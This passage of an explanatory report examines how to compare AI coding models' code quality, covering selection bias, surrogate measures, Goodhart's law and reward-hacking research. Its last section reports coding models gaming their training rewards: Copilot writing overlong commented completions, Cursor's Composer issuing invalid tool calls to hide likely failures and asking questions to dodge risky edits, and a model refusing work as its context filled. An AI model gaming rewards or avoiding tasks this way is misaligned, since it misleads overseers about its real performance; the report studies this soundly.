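A now looks worse on both kinds of task, even though the company has adjusted for difficulty. If the manager were right 95% of the time, B would still look slightly better on the tasks labelled easy, at 3.1% against 3.4%. Real studies usually have much less information about difficulty than this. The categories that Pinna and colleagues used describe the kind of work rather than its difficulty, and a bug fix can be anything from correcting a misspelt button label to finding a fault that appears once a month.

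### Merged code is a selected sample

Most of the defect and churn studies described so far began with merged code, after reviewers had rejected a different share of each model's work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents. Projects merged 82.6% of those from Codex and 43.0% of those from Copilot, so a study of merged code would leave out less than a fifth of Codex's pull requests and more than half of Copilot's. Pinna and colleagues also started from 33,596 pull requests, but kept only those that were closed, came from projects with permissive licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than their creator. In that sample, projects had accepted 68.0% of Copilot's pull requests.

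The effect of review on a comparison depends on which defects reviewers can see. Suppose models A and B each open 1,000 pull requests, and 100 of each model's pull requests contain a defect. A's defects are mostly visible, such as a missing price on a page, and reviewers reject 70 of them. B's are mostly hidden, such as a total that is wrong only for refunds, and reviewers reject 20. Reviewers merge everything else.

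| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected with a defect | 70 | 20 |
| Merged with a defect | 30 | 80 |
| Merged without a defect | 900 | 900 |
| Defect rate in merged code | 3.2% | 8.2% |

For the shop's customers, B is clearly worse, because they encounter 80 of its defects and only 30 of A's. But the two models wrote defective code equally often, and the last row leaves out the time reviewers spent on A's rejected work. A's defect rate in merged code could even fall if A wrote more defective code. If 200 of its pull requests had visible defects and reviewers rejected 180 of them, the rate would be only 2.4%.

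Random assignment makes the tasks that go to A and B alike on average, but it doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers then remove different kinds of changes from each group. The company therefore needs to account for every task it assigned, including rejected and abandoned tasks, as the table does. A count of defects per assigned task isn't enough by itself, since a model whose work nobody merged would have a count of zero.

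In some projects, code is merged with little independent review. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 public pull requests by developers who used Claude Code. The developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. Defects that reviewers elsewhere would have rejected can enter the main code of such projects and raise the recorded defect rate of whichever model the projects' owners prefer.

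### Review as a cause and as a consequence

A rule that two people must approve every change exists before anyone chooses a model. If teams with such a rule prefer B, the rule is a confounder, and the company should adjust for it. But how closely someone reads a particular change can depend on the model. If B's code looks polished, programmers may trust it and check it less. Less careful review is then a mediator, a step through which B affects the outcome, and so it is part of B's effect.

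Suppose models A and B each introduce 10 defects per 100 changes, and careful review catches 60% of them while less careful review catches none. Programmers carefully review 80% of A's changes but only 40% of B's, which leaves 5.2 defects per 100 changes from A and 7.6 from B. A company that is choosing a model and doesn't expect its programmers' habits to change should use these figures without adjusting for review, because they describe the model's total effect. A researcher who asks whether B's training objective produced worse code needs to compare the models under the same review. If programmers carefully reviewed every change, 4 defects per 100 changes would remain from each model.

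It's hard to use existing records to compare models A and B under equally careful review. Programmers may reserve careful review for the changes that worry them, so B's carefully reviewed changes could be its riskiest ones, which would make B look worse than A. A better method is to give reviewers random samples of both models' changes, without the models' names, and the same amount of time for each. Hiding the names also keeps reviewers from trusting a model because of its company's reputation, which has nothing to do with how the company trained it.

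Many other things also have one part that comes before the model and another that follows from it.

| | Before the model: adjust for it | Result of the model: part of its total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The user's usual skill | Extra prompts needed to correct the model |
| Tests | Tests already in the project | Tests the model writes |
| Review | The project's rules | How closely people read the change |
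| Size | The work requested | The number of lines changed |
| Files | The part of the system the task concerns | New files the model chooses to create |

Records often don't show whether a difference in review comes from the project or from the model's code. For example, Pinna and colleagues found that Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews and Codex's averaged 1.39. This could mean that Copilot's users work in stricter projects, or that reviewers found more to correct in Copilot's code. Adjusting for the number of reviews would be sensible in the first case but would hide part of Copilot's effect in the second.

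Rahman and colleagues found that people were much slower to change lines in files that the pull request had created (a hazard ratio of 0.57) and in test files (0.59). Supervised agents had more of both. If the tasks called for new files and tests, the analysis should adjust for them, but if the agents tend to create new files where a person would have edited an old one, adjusting removes a real difference between agents and people. Adjusting made little difference in this dataset. For edits that altered the code's structure, the hazard ratio within repositories went from 0.72 to 0.74.

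### Comparing within repositories

Comparing changes made with models A and B only within the same repository removes differences between projects, such as age, review rules and existing tests. Researchers don't have to measure these differences, as long as they stay the same during the study. But programmers may give one model more of the hard tasks within a repository, so the comparison can still rank A and B in the wrong order. Programmers' experience can also bias the comparison if, for example, experienced programmers prefer A and beginners prefer B.

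The method also discards a lot of data. Only 10 of the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues studied contained both Devin's code and code from the agents that people supervise, so a direct comparison of the two could use only those 10.

Comparing code only within repositories removes differences between projects, but it also changes which projects the comparison describes. Both effects changed Devin's hazard ratio, which was 0.90 across all repositories. Limiting the calculation to repositories that Devin shared with people lowered the ratio to 0.62, and comparing lines only within each of those repositories then raised it to 1.06, though all three estimates are very uncertain. Projects that use both A and B may also be unusual, for instance because they are replacing one with the other.

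### Comparing before and after a switch

A company that switches from model A to model B can compare its code before and after, but other things will have changed too. It may have hired people or started a new product. Difference-in-differences adjusts for this by subtracting the change in a similar group that didn't switch. Suppose the average number of code-checker warnings rises from 100 to 150 in projects that switched, and from 100 to 120 in projects that didn't. The estimated effect is 50 − 20 = 30 warnings. This relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that the projects that switched would also have gained 20 warnings if they hadn't switched.

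He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub for Cursor's settings files, found 806 repositories that had adopted it, and dated each adoption by the first such file. They compared these with 1,380 repositories that had never adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous months.

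They then estimated what each adopting project's figure would have been without Cursor, using the project's usual level, the general level that month, and changing features such as the number of contributors. They subtracted this estimate from the actual figure. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes parallel trends more plausible but can't prove that they would have continued without Cursor.

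After projects adopted Cursor, warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. The number of lines added jumped at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. Much of the increase in warnings seems to come from projects having more code. In a further analysis that controlled for code growth, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

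This is much better evidence than a comparison of projects with and without Cursor, but a settings file shows only that someone set up Cursor, not how much the team used it. Of the 806 repositories, 382 also contained signs that people may have used other AI tools, and programmers in the comparison group may have used such tools without leaving a trace. The method controls for constant differences between projects and for changes that affect all projects alike, but not for changes within a project that coincide with adoption. If a team adopted Cursor because it was about to build something complicated, its code would have become more complex anyway.

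The main limitation for comparing A and B is that Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies, and He and colleagues didn't know which ones the teams had used. Comparing them with this design requires a date on which one known model replaced another, preferably for a reason unrelated to the work.

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had used the model in the three days before the ban and compared them with 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Among the 297, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and most of the rest named Opus 4.8. The developers hadn't chosen to switch, so their choice of model for each task couldn't explain a difference between the periods before and during the ban.

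When Fable 5 was available, projects merged 1.4 percentage points more of these developers' pull requests within a week (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua compared whole periods with and without access, regardless of which model the developers had used for each pull request. After the ban ended, only 26.9% of their pull requests named Fable 5, and comparing those with the rest would have reintroduced confounding from developers choosing a model to suit the task.

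The study is a good example of how to compare two models, but it provides little evidence about code quality. Before Fable 5's release, 92.7% of the group's pull requests were already merged within a week, mostly by their own authors, so that rate had little room to improve. People could also have postponed their hardest work during the ban, although Hua found no meaningful change in the type of work or drop in the number of pull requests. Finally, the two models differ in more than their training objectives.

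### Random assignment and the people who avoid it

If a company assigns tasks to models A and B at random, the two groups of tasks will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. This works only if people accept the assignment, and a recent experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how people can undermine it.

In August 2025, METR began testing whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. Each developer described a task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from an earlier METR study took an estimated 18% less time and new participants took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) called these results unreliable, mainly because of selection.

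Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

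When developers withhold tasks before randomization, the tasks done with and without AI are still comparable, but the result applies only to the tasks they submitted. METR expects the missing tasks to be ones where AI helps most, so the estimate is probably too low for the developers' work as a whole. When developers abandon tasks after randomization, the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable, and the estimate can be wrong even for the tasks in the study.

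An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), illustrates how much selection could have affected the result. The overall speedup was about 6%, but it rose to about 20% in an attempt to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. The analyst deliberately chose values that favoured a large speedup, so the 20% figure isn't a best estimate.

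A test of model A against model B should have less of this problem, because nobody has to work without AI and the company can hide which model is in use. Programmers may still notice that one model suits them better, and abandon a task or redo it with another tool. To keep the groups alike, the company should use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each task under the model assigned to it, even if the programmer later switched. This makes the difference between the models look smaller if many people switch, but it prevents the switching from favouring one of them.

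The company also has to decide what to assign at random.

| Unit | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The same person uses both models on the same project | One task can contain requests to both models |
| Task | Each piece of work belongs to one model | People can withhold or abandon tasks |
| User | Includes changes in habits and trust | Users differ in skill and edit each other's code |
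| Repository | Keeps the two models' code apart | There are few repositories, and they differ greatly |

METR considered letting each developer use AI on all of their tasks or on none. It expected this design to reduce selection of tasks but increase selection of developers, and to give a less precise estimate. A company that assigns whole repositories loses even more precision, so it needs a larger study.

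### When the models edit each other's code

The usual analysis of a randomised experiment assumes that assigning one task to model A doesn't affect the outcome of another task. Violations of this assumption, which statisticians call interference, are hard to avoid in a shared repository because later tasks build on code from earlier ones. If model A writes a confusing date function on Monday and model B has to extend it on Tuesday, a resulting defect would count against B.

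Code from different authors is closely mixed in Xia and Miller's data. Each repository used 2.4 agents on average. Of the commits that changed agents' code, 46,320 (77%) also changed human code and 13,729 did not. Xia and Miller had to exclude the 46,320 mixed commits when they compared the reasons for later changes to agents' code and human code.

Interference between models that share a repository can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose that model A, working alone in a repository, causes 8 defects per 100 tasks, 4 from mistakes in its new code and 4 from the difficulty of working with its earlier code. Model B, working alone, causes 4, with 2 from each source. If the company assigns tasks at random within one repository, both models work with the same mixture of old code, which causes about 3 defects per 100 tasks for either. The measured rates are then about 7 for A and 5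 for B, a difference of 2 instead of 4.

| | A's defects per 100 tasks | B's defects per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate repositories | 8 | 4 |
| Shared repository | 7 | 5 |

The measured difference in the shared repository is 2, which is correct for the next task the company assigns there. But replacing A with B everywhere would eventually save 4. A test within a shared repository therefore misses the half of the benefit that comes from more maintainable code.

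Churn can be even more misleading, because in a shared repository it depends on who edits the code as well as who wrote it. Suppose that when each model works alone in a repository, A rewrites 2% of the existing lines each month and B rewrites 6%. If they share a repository, each doing half the work and rewriting lines regardless of who wrote them, about 4% of each model's lines change every month, and the threefold difference disappears. If B rewrote only A's lines, A would appear to have the higher churn, although B did most of the rewriting.

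Assigning a model to each user doesn't prevent this if the users share a repository. Assigning a model to each repository does, except where repositories are indirectly linked, such as by shared libraries or programmers who move between teams. A company with only a few repositories might instead alternate the models, using A one month and B the next. Every user and project then works with both, but B starts from code that A has already changed, and defects in A's code may not appear until B's month.

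## Why a good predictor of quality can fail after training

A well-run experiment can establish that model B's code really has less churn than model A's. It can't establish that B's code is better if training has changed what low churn means. The argument runs as follows:

1. In code that people wrote without regard to churn, high churn predicts defects.
2. Training a model to lower churn changes how it produces code.
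3. The old connection between churn and defects therefore need not hold for that model's code.

The best evidence that churn predicts defects comes from Nagappan and Ball's study of Windows, which examined large components rather than single lines. Churn can predict defects without causing them. For instance, vague requirements can lead to both mistakes and rewriting. Churn is then a useful warning sign, but reducing it without clarifying the requirements leaves the cause of the mistakes in place.

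Whether churn still predicts defects after training depends on how training changes the model's code. If B lowers churn only by making fewer mistakes, defects fall too, and churn remains a good measure. Churn tracks defects less closely if B lowers it in ways that don't affect defects, such as putting code in new files, where Rahman and colleagues found that people change lines much more slowly. Both kinds of change can happen in the same training run. The model that the Qwen Team trained on user reactions in *The Verification Horizon* also passed more tests, so at least some of what it learned was useful by another standard.

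The argument therefore removes a reason to trust the measure but does not prove it wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, which predict human preferences and supply the reward in much of today's training. A reward model that fits the existing data well may still predict preferences poorly once another model has been trained to maximize its reward.

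### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug's effect on survival would take years to measure. They often use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the later outcome, but a surrogate that predicts the outcome well can still mislead them about a treatment's effect.

The best-known case of a surrogate improving while the outcome it stood for got much worse involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart problems. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress them saved lives after a heart attack. It randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but after an average of ten months 63 of the patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 (3.5%) on placebo, according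 to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

A measure can therefore predict an outcome among untreated patients and fail to show what a treatment does to them. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion. Once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the risk of the true outcome. For coding models, with 30-day churn as the surrogate, the criterion becomes

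chance of a later defect, given churn and training objective = chance of a later defect, given churn alone.

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so changes with different churn must have different risks. Prentice illustrated the criterion with breast cancer screening, using a diagnosis of advanced cancer as the surrogate. Screening may change how many women receive that diagnosis, but it must not change the risk of death among women with or without it. Similarly, a training objective may change how much code people rewrite, but it must not change how risky the rewritten code or the kept code is.

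Suppose that people rewrite 12% of A's changes within 30 days and 8% of B's. The table shows two possibilities for B.

| | A | B, if the criterion holds | B, if its kept code is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes rewritten within 30 days | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Later defects in rewritten changes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Later defects in kept changes | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Later defects overall | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.5% |

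In the last column, B has less churn than A, and rewritten changes have more defects than kept ones for both models, yet B causes more defects overall. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. It could arise here if B's training removed the faults that users see immediately but left the silent ones. B would lose its advantage if the defect rate in its kept changes rose from 2% to 2.35%, which is much less than a doubling.

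Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that meet several published criteria. It could happen, for example, when a company compares only average churn. Suppose the risk of a later defect depends only on churn, and is 1% for a change with 3% churn, 2% at 12% and 20% at 53%. All of A's changes have 12% churn. Of B's changes, 90% have 3% churn and 10% have 53%, so B's average churn is 8%, which is lower than A's. But B's defect rate is 2.9% and A's is 2%, because B's few heavily rewritten changes are so risky. A company should therefore compare the spread of churn as well as the average.

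*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The criterion is also hard to check, because a company would need long-run defect records for both models, which it had hoped to avoid collecting. Even with those records, a test may find no remaining effect of the training objective only because there is too little data.

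The effort would be worthwhile if the company could reuse the result for later models, but Prentice defined a surrogate only relative to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, churn might be a good surrogate for comparing several models trained on tests but a bad one for comparing any of them with B. A surrogate that fails in one comparison won't automatically fail in another, either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result too readily to patients unlike those in the trial. If training on churn went wrong in one case, that would be a reason to check B, but it wouldn't prove that B's code is bad.

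### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The coding examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Mechanism | Coding example |
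|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | Developers test 50 versions of a model and release the one with the lowest churn, which had partly been lucky in its test users |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship fails | Small changes tend to have fewer defects, so a model learns to make tiny ones and adds a special case for every symptom |
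| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what connects it to the goal | A model puts its code in separate files, where people edit less, and the code has as many defects as before |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the measure | A model labels its files as machine-generated because the program that counts churn skips such files |

The forms often occur together, but they call for different responses. Developers can correct for regressional error if they know how noisy the score is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal error is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply in a range nobody has yet observed. More data from ordinary code doesn't help much once a model's code has moved outside the range those data cover.

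### How much a noisy score can tell

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model's score is its true quality plus noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The noise averages zero. Then

expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A model that scores 2 units above average is then expected to be only 1 unit better than average, and the other unit is noise. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, a model with the same score would be expected to be only half a unit better than average.

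Under this form of the law, expected differences in quality are smaller than differences in score but run in the same direction. A model that scores 2 above average is probably better than one that scores 1 above, though the expected difference in quality is only half a unit. If the assumptions hold, noise alone therefore can't explain cases where a higher score goes with worse code.

One of those assumptions is that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with other kinds of noise. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality. Churn can't fall below zero, but it can mislead in a similar way at that extreme. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes have no churn because they are in files nobody opens, and 50 of the other 900 have none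 because they are excellent. Then two thirds of the changes with a perfect score have it only because nobody opens their files.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it comes from luck or from a lasting property of the code. If the version with the lowest churn scored well because of the users it happened to get, its score should drop from 2 to about 1 in a new test with other users. If people leave its code alone because it looks finished, new users will do the same and the score will stay at 2. Training can only teach a model things that recur, so a reward reinforces the lasting errors, which repeating the measurement doesn't reveal.

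### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, under a strict definition of safety, it is nearly impossible to find a proxy that can't go wrong in this way. Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a coding model's policy is its way of writing code. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way, and unhackable otherwise.

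Their main theorem is that, when every policy is allowed, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, except in the trivial cases where the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

The core of the argument compares policies with mixtures of the best and worst ones. Suppose low churn and true quality agree on which policies those are. At the start of each task, a 60% mixture picks the best policy with 60% probability and otherwise picks the worst. Now suppose another policy matches the 60% mixture on churn but only the 40% mixture on quality. It has a better churn score than the 50% mixture but worse quality, so churn is hackable. To rule out such pairs, each policy must match the same mixture on churn as on quality, and then both measures rank all policies identically.

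The problem remains even if only policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy are allowed, because there are still infinitely many of them, including small variations in every direction. If only a finite number of policies is allowed, useful unhackable proxies always exist, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. A company choosing between two finished models is in this position, since it only needs a measure that ranks those two correctly. Training, however, searches through a practically unlimited range of policies, so a measure can be safe for choosing between models that weren't trained on it but unsafe as a reward.

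The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Its more important limit is that a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in quality is tiny and no training run would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Because the theorem proves only that a failure is possible, it doesn't support the stronger claim in *The Verification Horizon*, which cites their work in calling reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation toward an imperfect objective.

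*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical definition. A proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. For B, the natural reference is the base model that it shares with A. By this standard, a reward for kept edits would have failed if it eventually produced worse code than the base model writes, but not if B merely improved less than its churn suggests.

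### When more training makes things worse

Optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with language models of the GPT-3 generation, on written instructions rather than specifically on code. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and used the gold model to score the results.

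They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-*n*, it followed the curve

gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*),

where *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 at *d* = 2 and is back at zero at *d* = 4. The team fitted the curve to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

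Under the simple noise model, the gold score should never fall while the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in gold score mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimisation led to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They didn't expect the experiment to capture the adversarial form, because their models were too weak to produce it, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold for stronger models.

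*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that similar behaviour also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model has finished its first pass through the training data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory it grows roughly with

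√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and *K* is the permitted distance from the original model (the square of *d* above). Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks doing harm. Data help, but very slowly. As *M* rises from 600 to 300,000, the range of their experiments, √(log *M*) increases by only about 40%. The predicted form fitted the best gold scores closely for proxies of three sizes, with *R*² between 0.95 and 0.99, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. As in the 2022 study, a model stood in for people. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model.

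These curves measure the gap between a proxy and the judge it imitates. If B's developers reward it with users' actual decisions, that gap disappears because there is no imitation to exploit, but a gap remains between what users decide and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues named this second gap as the main thing their experiment left out, since people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Fresh user data can keep a reward model up to date, but if users still can't see a fault when they accept an edit, the new data will contain the same mistake.

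### What this means for A and B

Suppose the share of lines that survive 30 days depends on quality and appeal, where appeal is anything that makes people leave code alone without making the code better. Training raises the quality of both models' code by 1 unit. Rewarding B for edits that users keep also raises the appeal of its code by 1 unit. B then scores 2 on survival and A scores 1, although their code is equally good.

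The correction for noise doesn't solve this, because halving the scores to 1 for B and 0.5 for A still favours B. The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to training, but here the training objective caused the error.

Two measures overlap here if something other than quality improves both. B's developers didn't reward 30-day survival, but a polished appearance can help an edit last through both the working session and the following month. Measures with different names can therefore overlap heavily. In Xiaomi's comparison, the training grader and the final reviewer were different models, but they applied the same five criteria.

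Overlap can also favour A. A learned to pass tests, so its test results may partly reflect skills that matter only in tests. The company can use the direction of the bias when it interprets results. If B passes more tests than A, that is fairly strong evidence for B, because any overlap would have helped A. If A's code survives longer than B's, that is strong evidence for A. If each model wins on the measure closest to its own reward, the results suggest that both kinds of training worked as designed, but they provide very little evidence about which model writes better code.

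We can only learn how far overlap distorts a real comparison by measuring it. Kadam's demonstration showed little improvement outside the reward, but the Qwen Team's model also improved on tests. A large lead for B on 30-day survival could therefore come from better code, greater appeal or both, and we can't tell which from the survival data alone.

### When the measure is the goal

B's developers could reply that it is fair to judge a model by what it was trained to do. If the company wants edits that users keep, B is better at what the company wants. This reply is correct whenever the measure is the goal, because Goodhart's law applies only when the two differ.

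A training signal can nearly match code quality when the code has a short life. Suppose an analyst needs a script to rename 400 image files, checks that the names are right and deletes the script. Nobody will maintain it, and the analyst can see the whole result, so the analyst's acceptance nearly matches the script's quality. Tests can match quality just as closely for a sorting function, if the specification is complete and the tests cover it thoroughly.

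For code that stays in use, the company can ask whether it would still be satisfied with B's score if it knew how B had achieved it. It would be if users kept an edit because it worked, but not if they kept it because the fault was hidden. In the second case, kept edits were only a proxy for quality. The same applies when the repair work falls on someone who had no part in the decision, such as a programmer who has to fix an edit months after a colleague accepted it.

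Hardly anyone wants low churn for its own sake, but rewriting code takes time, whatever the reason for it. If B's lower churn saves the company 100 hours of rework in the first month, the company can count those hours in B's favour even if B's code is no better than A's, as long as it also counts the hours people later spend on defects in the code they kept.

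## How coding models have exploited the measures they were trained on

GitHub and Cursor, which sell AI coding tools, have both tuned their models to make suggestions and edits that programmers accept or keep. Both have described what went wrong, and theirs are the closest public accounts of training like model B's.

### Copilot and the length of suggestions

GitHub's Copilot began as a tool that suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* compared survey answers from 2,047 early users with logs from early 2022 of what those users had done with its suggestions. The figure in the logs that best predicted how productive people felt was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted, with a correlation of 0.24. Measures of whether accepted text was still there after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes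 or 10 minutes were all worse predictors, and the shorter intervals generally predicted better than the longer ones.

The researchers explain this by noting that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer soon changes it, so very early rewriting may not be a sign of bad code. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers, and people can feel productive without having good code. Ten minutes is also too short for most defects to appear.

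GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reported that focusing heavily on this rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to optimise for accepted-and-retained characters as well, which measures how much suggested text stays in the final code. The two measures can disagree even when users keep everything they accept, because acceptance rate counts each suggestion equally, whatever its length.

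| Style of suggestion | Characters in each | Accepted out of 10 | Retained characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of words and lines | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Whole functions | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| The same functions with long comments | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |

The acceptance rate favours short completions, although they save little typing. Counting retained characters favours whole functions, especially those with unnecessary comments. A similar problem arose during training, when an early version of the model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning produced overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary commentary, but doesn't say which part of the reward had favoured length.

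Programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters from the released model than from its predecessor, and their acceptance rate was 12% higher. GitHub was trying to raise both measures, so the gains are weak evidence of whether the code needed fewer repairs later. GitHub also ran tests on the suggested code and had programmers try the model, but it published no figures on defects or churn.

### Suggesting less often

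A model can also raise its acceptance rate by staying quiet. Cursor built this into the reward for Tab, its own tool for suggesting edits. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

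0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Nearly all of the improvement in the acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This was intended, and users benefited because fewer bad suggestions interrupted them. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become much better at writing code.

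### Cursor's live training

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, uses those rewards to adjust the model and checks the result on a set of benchmarks. If the benchmarks show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

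In a randomised comparison between versions, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The post doesn't specify how long an edit had to last to count as persistent, or exactly how the reward combined the signals. Both results are close to what the training encouraged.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples. A defect study that leaves out abandoned tasks has a similar flaw, because it also drops the worst attempts from the data.

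In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It therefore began asking the user clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Such questions are often helpful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

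Suppose a model receives 70 safe tasks and 30 risky ones. Users keep 95% of its edits on the safe tasks and 50% on the risky ones.

| | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept | Kept edits per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 100 | 81.5 | 81.5% | 81.5 |
| Avoids 6 risky tasks | 94 | 78.5 | 83.5% | 78.5 |
| Avoids all 30 risky tasks | 70 | 66.5 | 95.0% | 66.5 |

Avoiding six tasks raises the share of kept edits by about 2.5%, slightly more than the gain Cursor reported. Composer's gain may not have come from avoidance, because Cursor tracked how often the model made edits and corrected the problem. But a rise of this size is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the model attempted.

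Cursor also judges its products by how much of their code survives. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The company uses it to compare versions of the harness, the program that supplies the model with files and tools. Cursor treats a low Keep Rate as a sign that the agent's first response was poor. Using Keep Rate to compare Composer with a model trained only on tests would favour Composer.

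Heule and Katz also mention a model that began refusing work as its context window (the text it can process at once) filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Changing its instructions made the refusals less common. Heule and Katz don't trace the refusals to any reward, so the example shows only that models sometimes attempt less.

### Are real users harder to fool?

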